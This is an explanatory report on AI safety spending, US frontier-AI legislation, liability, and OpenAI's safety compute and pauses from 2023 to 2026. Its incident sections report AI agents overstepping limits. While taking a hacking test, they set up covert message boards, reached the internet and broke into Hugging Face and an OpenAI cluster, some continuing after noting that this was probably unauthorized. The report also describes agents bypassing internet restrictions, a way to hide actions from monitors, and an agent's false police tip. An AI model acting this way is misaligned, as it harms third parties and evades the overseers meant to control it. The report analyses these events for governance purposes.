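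The fine is also small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation while debating the bill, according to the legislative analysis *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). A company that spends $20 billion a year spends $1 million about every half hour. The same amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which excludes some near misses, the kind of event NASA and BP most needed to study.

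Other states are adding to these duties. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit would make it harder for a company to neglect its own framework without anyone noticing.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain federal charters, as banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company would have an independent chief safety officer who answers to the board, and that executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. An executive who could go to prison for signing a false certification has a strong reason to ask what the safety team lacks. However, Jayapal has published only a framework, which doesn't yet define an "AI company".

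### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

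Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three bills. It relies on independent organizations to verify what companies do and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, even before the companies used them internally. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said she wanted a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

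These bills would affect budgets mainly by making the launch date depend on testing. If a model can't go on sale until it passes a test, the head of training has almost as much reason as the head of safety to want the testing team to have enough chips. The head of training has much less reason to want this in a company where safety work only delays revenue. But the company would also have little reason to fund safety work that the test doesn't cover, so research on a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for could end up with less money than before.

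The SAFE AI Act could go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the inputs to its frontier models. A cap on the compute used for capability research would leave the company with chips it could use only for safety work or serving customers. But most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is a long time when companies release new models every few months. Only the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

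A bill's details can matter as much as its general approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill that two representatives introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

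### How liability changes the amount worth spending

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the more usual negligence rule, victims have to show that the company was careless, which is hard when the evidence is on its own servers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reported in October that strict liability was winning support as AI companies disclosed more incidents with rogue agents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The European Union, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI liability directive.

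An invented example shows how liability would change the safety budget. Suppose a company's AI agent could cause an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion. With no safety spending, the chance is 4% a year, and every $40 million of yearly safety spending halves it. The last three columns give the company's total yearly cost in millions of dollars, which is its safety spending plus the damages it would pay on average.

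| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Victims recover in one case out of four | Strict liability | Strict liability, company worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| 40 | 2% | 90 | 240 | 60 |
| 80 | 1% | 105 | 180 | 90 |
| 120 | 0.5% | 133 | 170 | 125 |
| 160 | 0.25% | 166 | 185 | 163 |

With no liability, a company that cares only about profit spends nothing on safety. If victims recover their losses in one case out of four, it minimizes its total costs by spending $40 million. Under strict liability the company bears the whole loss, so the amount that minimizes its costs rises to $120 million, which is also the best amount for society. The head of safety can then show the finance department that the work saves money instead of appealing to anyone's conscience. A negligence rule could produce the same result if courts punished any company that spent less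 than $120 million, but they would have to know the right figure, which nobody currently knows.

Bankruptcy explains the last column. A company worth $1 billion would go bankrupt after paying only a tenth of the damage, so spending nothing on safety becomes its cheapest choice again. Small AI companies do go bankrupt. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

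A company worth $1 trillion has much more to lose. Halving a 1% yearly chance of losing everything is worth $5 billion a year to its owners, far more than most safeguards cost. But if the same disaster would cost the world $50 trillion, halving the chance is worth $250 billion a year to society, so liability alone might still not persuade the company to pause for a year.

Compulsory insurance could help with smaller companies, since an insurer would charge careless ones more and want to inspect their safety work. But insurers need many independent losses that they can predict from past records. A single AI failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once, and there are no past AI disasters on which to base premiums. Nuclear power has a similar problem. American reactor operators carry private insurance and share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits their liability above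 that. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on nuclear power, aviation software and other fields to propose safety documentation for AI companies. They argue that secrecy about testing makes it hard to establish who is liable when something goes wrong.

Damages are also paid long after the budget is decided. A lawsuit can take years, and by then the executive who refused the chips may have sold his shares and left. Kahn's article warns of other drawbacks, including a possible loss of open-source AI. A developer can't monitor or recall a model that anyone can download, so it may stop publishing models if it is liable for everything users do with them.

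### Officials have to enforce the rules

Binding rules don't entirely remove the need for committed leaders, because public officials still have to choose to enforce them. Officials also have to be able to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, it would have to approve models it hadn't properly tested or delay safe ones until companies complained to Congress.

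Officials could also choose not to use much of the power the bills would give them. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to limit capability growth but apparently wouldn't require it to. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing if the developer challenged it. An official who thinks the risks are exaggerated would rarely issue such an order.

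Officials' attitudes change too, sometimes quickly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Trump administration spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, then shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose all such incidents immediately, which Kahn called the closest the administration had come to mandating anything. As OpenAI and Microsoft had done, the administration acted only after an embarrassing incident.

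Company leaders also influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later Amodei published a stricter outline. It would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lawmakers who rely on the companies for expertise may end up adopting whichever version the companies are promoting at the time.

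Whether there is a federal law at all may depend on President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" instead (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

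Still, a law changes what an indifferent leader has to do. A chief executive can cut a voluntary safety budget quickly and without telling anyone, but Congress would have to vote to repeal a statutory minimum, and a company that quietly ignored it would risk exposure by auditors or whistleblowers. Binding rules also differ in how much they depend on government officials. A minimum share leaves officials little discretion, and the AI Futures Project notes that it is harder to use against a company the government dislikes than a system based on judgments of risk. A duty to provide suitable resources depends heavily on a well-informed regulator. Liability depends least on the administration in power, because victims can sue without its permission, though only after the harm has happened.

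## Whether executives' promises become resources: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

No law obliged OpenAI to keep the safety promises it made in 2023, so its executives could choose whether to keep them. The company is the best-documented case because former employees have talked to reporters and because it published long accounts of its own security failures in 2026. Sam Altman ran it throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed him, but its treatment of safety work changed greatly. In 2023 and 2024 it withheld computing power that it had publicly promised to a safety team, according to people who knew the team's work. In 2026 it stopped training its newest models while it improved its safeguards.

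### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, which OpenAI admitted it did not know how to do. The company pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

In spring 2023, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for an in-house team, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. The compute OpenAI promised the team was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the reporters that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI had a business reason to make the promise whether or not its executives expected to keep it.

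The words "secured to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of the company's compute as it grew. AI companies' compute grows very fast. Suppose a company has secured 100 units, uses them all in the first year, and then triples its total every year. Twenty percent of the original 100 is 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. The table shows the team's share of the company's compute under three readings of the pledge.

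| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Team gets 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Team gets 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Team gets 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even a company that kept the most generous version of this promise would be giving the team less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year. A fifth of each year's compute would total 800 units over the four years, 40 times the 20 units in the first and third readings. These numbers are invented, but the team's share would decline in the same way at any company that grows quickly.

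OpenAI apparently never chose between the readings of its promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work as saying that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the computing power at the end.

### What the team received

About six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute and that the team got far less than 20%. The team had to apply for compute through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter, so a four-year project would need approval 16 times.

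Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, even though the team's total use never came close to the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

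Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the article, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

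Some of the same people may have talked to both publications, so the number of independent sources behind these accounts is unclear, and members of a team that lost a budget fight are not neutral about it. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and at the time OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known of that clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. In the accounts' favor, Leike complained about compute publicly and under his own name, and OpenAI could have answered him by publishing one figure.

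Whether a share of 1% to 2% broke the promise depends on how the compute was meant to be spread over the four years. In the example, a team that gets 5 units every year has 5% of the company's compute in the first year, so 1% or 2% would be well short. If most of the compute was due in later years, 1% would be on schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before it received the larger allocations. The four years officially run until July 2027, and OpenAI has grown so much that it could probably now supply the whole amount with a small fraction of its chips (in the example, 0.7% of the fourth year's total). That might satisfy the wording of the promise, but the research was supposed to be done before the models became dangerous.

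The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never came back to work after Altman returned, although he formally stayed at the company until May 2024. The sources said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, so the boardroom fight probably made it worse rather than caused it.

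This is fairly good evidence that leaders' attitudes matter, but it also shows how little one committed leader can do after losing his standing with the others. The pledge had no yearly schedule, and the executives who controlled the chips apparently lost nothing by ignoring it, so it depended on their goodwill every quarter.

### Resignations and closed teams

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. Sutskever, by contrast, said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it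 was dissolving the team and moving them to other work.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They were more interested in testing models under development than in theorizing about how to control future ones. That research strategy is defensible, and they may have sincerely believed in it. But at least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

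OpenAI later closed two more teams. It closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote at the time that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team it had formed in September 2024 to promote its mission inside and outside the company. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

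Achiam had left by August 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, had also left by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The closures do not prove that OpenAI was doing less safety work overall. It reassigned most of the researchers and has never published a count of its safety staff. But each closure removed a leader whose job was to ask for resources for the team's work, and new managers may give the reassigned researchers other work. The Superalignment team could at least cite the figure OpenAI had publicly pledged to it, but OpenAI made no comparable pledge to the two later teams.

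### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023. The team's job was narrower and more practical than Superalignment's, and closer to the testing that Altman and Brockman said they wanted.

The Financial Times reported on August 17, 2026, that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial to its article.

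Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. If Jain can collect their findings, compare them and take a single objection to Altman, OpenAI's account is fair and the change may be small. If each of them mostly answers to a product or research manager, the Financial Times' description is more accurate. Nobody seems to have lost a job over the change, so a headcount would not settle the disagreement either.

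### The Hugging Face break-in

On August 26, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in, with a longer technical report. The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. The models worked in sandboxes but could download software packages from a shared server. On May 12, a software agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and answered them, and the server became an unintended message board. Two weeks later, an agent discovered how to make the server fetch pages from the internet.

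In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server offline. The leaders who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen in May. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, and the company restarted its tests. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

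The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. On July 10, one found working login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers. Some agents noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorized and continued, while others refused to take part.

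Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until July 19. By then, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI already had monitors that might have prevented this. They checked models' written reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but OpenAI ran them only on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate is probably too optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind. OpenAI also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used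 in ChatGPT.

So the failure was partly one of allocation, because OpenAI had researched and built the safeguards but did not apply them to a test of hacking ability. Running them everywhere would have taken more compute, though OpenAI has not said that this was the reason. The late-May warning also resembles the concerns NASA engineers had before the Columbia accident. In both cases, people inside the organization saw the problem, but those who could stop the work did not understand it.

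### The slowdown

On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI shut down the system that ran code for training. It restored the system with tighter restrictions, then checked each kind of research work before letting it restart. It also locked away the model that had caused most of the damage.

OpenAI also announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter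 security rules. Altman wrote, "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely," and said he hoped the delay would not be too long, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

OpenAI described the full slowdown on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. OpenAI had also widened its monitoring and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

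Unlike the 2023 pledge, these measures used resources immediately, and OpenAI published data on some of their effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20. In the week after the August 7 announcement, the computing power used by Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

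Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the compute in question, and that the total fell by only about 2% that week because researchers had found other uses for the chips. The August 7 restrictions therefore slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI most but did little to slow its research overall, which shows that a company can announce a dramatic-sounding pause and still use nearly all its chips. The restrictions probably still made OpenAI safer, because the other models were less capable of hacking.

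The slowdown also did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning, first to a limited set of organizations so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did cross the Critical threshold, according to Semafor. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The run OpenAI had put on hold in August was a separate one that was still to come.

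### A second pause, and the run left on hold

OpenAI's August rules called for a pause if staff could not clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

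OpenAI's response was stricter than in August. It gave up training that model and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It announced this on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected that it would need to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story.

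OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began. That count seems to start on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have been shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded by exploiting flaws that OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

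The largest run was still on hold on August 26, and it is less clear what happened to it afterward. OpenAI's October statement covers frontier training in general and does not mention that run, which may have restarted on October 1, restarted later, or been replaced by a different plan. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have given a restart date. Without one, it is impossible to tell how long OpenAI was willing to hold back its most expensive project, which would be the best measure of what OpenAI gave up by slowing down.

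### What changed when the chief executive did not

Altman's public statements only loosely fit the simplest explanation, which is that he came to take the danger more seriously. He wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out because it did not care about them, and in 2023 OpenAI warned of extinction when it launched the Superalignment team. His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" was much more cheerful. By August 2026 he was saying that model progress was "extremely rapid" and that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Such statements are a poor guide to who gets compute, because the Superalignment team went short of chips when OpenAI's warnings were most alarming.

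Between 2023 and 2026, the evidence changed much more than the rhetoric. In 2023, a request for safety compute was based on the risks of a future system that might never exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its own clusters, which an executive could see was a problem without any theory of superintelligence. The company made its first cuts on July 20, a day before it told the public that its models were responsible, so publicity cannot explain the initial response, though it might explain some of what followed. OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post that day named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

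The other development was the Astra finding, to which OpenAI's framework applied. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had required adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. Forlini reported that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. This promise was far more usable than the 20% pledge because it defined a threshold, set tests for it and specified a consequence. OpenAI also erred on the side of caution by treating a model that might be Critical as though it were, whereas uncertainty about the Superalignment pledge had disadvantaged the safety team.

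The framework can explain only part of the slowdown. Much of the two-week pause probably came before the Astra finding. OpenAI's August post did not date the pause, but the Los Angeles Times placed the company's first halt in July, and OpenAI's September account describes the pause together with the July 20 shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on July 25 that some AI safety experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have reached the threshold at which OpenAI's policies required a pause. OpenAI did not apply the Critical label to those models. Two weeks later, it provisionally applied the label to Astra, after it had already begun to tighten security.

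Outside pressure was growing at the same time. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models, and members of Congress were promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have damaged the sale. President Trump pushed the other way, saying in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

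Employees may have mattered more than politicians. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He is an outside observer, but his suggestion fits Leike's remark that the Superalignment team helped to retain staff. It also fits the New Yorker article's account of how, years earlier, OpenAI executives discussed raising money by making governments compete to fund the company, then dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman has said he was not serious about the idea. If fear of losing researchers lay behind both the 2023 pledge and the 2026 pause, then employees can force executives to make safety promises, but they have to keep checking how the company allocates its chips.

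Other companies provide a rough check on how much Altman personally mattered. Anthropic, which had a different chief executive and a more cautious reputation, insisted in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later it revealed that it had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it reported in late July, as Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Two companies with very different leaders reacted similarly to similar accidents, which suggests that the accidents caused much of the reaction. But Meta also had an accident that summer, and it was reportedly speeding up in August. Its model had escaped because an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, so Meta's executives may have seen less reason to doubt their own safeguards, and they may also have cared less.

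The people around Altman had also changed. Murati and McGrew left OpenAI in 2024, and Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. In the earlier period, the most senior advocate for safety compute was Sutskever, who had just tried to remove Altman. By August 2026 it was Pachocki, a trusted executive who also ran the research that had to stop and who announced the slowdown to reporters himself. For a safety team trying to get chips, this change may have mattered as much as Altman's beliefs.

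The slowdown has not yet shown that OpenAI's support for safety will last. It has continued through one product launch and one more accident, but only over a few months when alarm was widespread. OpenAI has also been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August because, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains, its models are now reaching levels that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the framework in 2023. California law requires OpenAI to follow whatever version it publishes, but its executives still decide whether that version includes a duty to pause.

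## What safety work costs a company

The cost to the company partly determines how readily executives accept a duty to pause or give safety researchers more chips. Much of that cost never appears in the company's accounts, because it is the value of what the company could have done with its chips instead. While the company is using a chip to test a model for deception, it can't use that chip to serve customers or train the next model.

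### Anthropic's compute accounts

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 share prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the bill into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $640 million for free users, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Paying customers therefore got no more than 27% of the compute, although they brought in $16.29 billion of revenue.

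The prospectus doesn't give a figure for safety spending. Anthropic reported that safety used 6% of its research compute in one week in July. If that share applied to the whole $5.93 billion, safety compute cost about $360 million in six months, or 4% of the compute bill and 2% of revenue. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because it relies on a single week and the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude.

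Anthropic could afford to double the amount. Doing so would have raised its operating loss for the half-year from $693 million to about $1.05 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion. But it lacks spare chips. The company says customers want more compute than it has, and it buys most of its capacity years ahead, so extra safety compute this month has to come from another team or from customers.

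Moving $360 million of compute from serving customers to safety would put about $2.4 billion of Anthropic's sales at risk, because each dollar the company spent on serving customers supported almost $7 of revenue. The real loss would be smaller, since Anthropic could turn away its least profitable work first. But it already keeps most of its chips for research while customers wait. Gan infers that its leaders value research on a chip more than the revenue the chip could earn, partly because research keeps them ahead of rivals. If so, safety teams will find it hardest to get chips that would otherwise go to capability research.

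### Moving five points of compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his allocation model to compare these two sources. The model covers the period leading up to AI that beats top human experts at everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

The pace of capability research follows the square root of its compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. The square root reflects the idea that extra chips bring diminishing returns, as they would in a lab that runs its most promising experiments first.

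Suppose the chief executive moves five points from capability research to safety. Research then has 45% of the compute instead of 50%, and its pace falls to √(45/50), or about 95% of what it was. The company's total compute doubles every six months, so its research capacity, which follows the square root, doubles every twelve. The finishing date T, in months, then solves

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / 0.949

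The right-hand side is about 2.93, so T is about 18.6 months and the company finishes about 18 days late. With constant compute it would finish about a month late. Growth in compute shortens the delay because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

If the five percentage points come from customers instead, capability research stays on schedule. Customers' share falls from 45% to 40%, and because the value of service also scales with the square root of their share, that value drops by about 6% until the period ends. Gan doesn't print either case, but his formulas give the results below.

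| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish | Value of service before the finish | Assumed chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 100% | 75% |
| Five points from capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.6 | Same share, but better models arrive later | 63% |
| Five points from customers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 18 | 94% | 65% |

Taking the chips from research lowers the risk slightly more, because it also gives safety researchers extra time before each more dangerous model arrives. Slowing down also means the company runs each dangerous model for longer, which adds risk, but in this case the extra time for safety research matters more.

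The main lesson for an executive is that the delay is short. Under the contest formula in Gan's work on AI races, a company level with two rivals would lower its chance of winning by about one percentage point if it finished 18 days late. The delay stays short under other assumptions. If the pace fell in full proportion to research compute, the company would finish after 18.8 months, and if its compute also stopped growing, it would finish after 20 months.

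A much larger shift would be harder to bear. Dean and Larsen illustrate pacing with a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The percentages are only illustrative, but under Gan's formulas such a cut would reduce the pace to about 55% and stretch 18 months to about 25. Like a year-long pause, a slowdown that large would probably require an agreement with rivals or a law.

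### When to spend it, and who should give it up

Gan's assumed chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% only if the company spends most of the extra safety compute early. Customers would then lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of 14.8% would reduce service by the same amount but cut the risk only to 58%.

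The better schedule gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start, and that share falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Early safety discoveries make every later model less dangerous. Giving up chips early also costs the company less, because the models it has to sell are weaker. OpenAI did nearly the reverse in 2026, when it expanded its monitoring after its models had already broken into another company.

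A company can take chips for safety work from customers or from capability research. The better choice depends on how soon customers can use the half of the company's compute that becomes free when capability research stops at the end of the period. If they can use it immediately, delaying the research makes them wait longer for a large improvement in service, so taking the safety compute from customers costs less overall. If they can't, a delay costs less, and capability research should give up some chips too.

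The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute research already uses. In Gan's calculations, a company that puts more than 64% of its compute into research should take the extra from there, regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests it should slow capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

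As in Gan's race model, the 75% starting risk is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project. He also took the project's judgment that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%, interpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research reduces risk a great deal, and much of the fall to 51% follows from that assumption. With a starting risk of 25% and a similar adjustment to the effect of the pause, the same approach cuts the risk to 14%.

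The results depend even more on the main version's assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint, for example because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In one variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost service leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. The model is more useful for comparing ways to trade service or time for safety than for predicting whether anyone will survive. Even for that comparison, it leaves out most of what worries a chief executive, because it has no prices or profit motive and represents competition only through a 12-month limit on delay.

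### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

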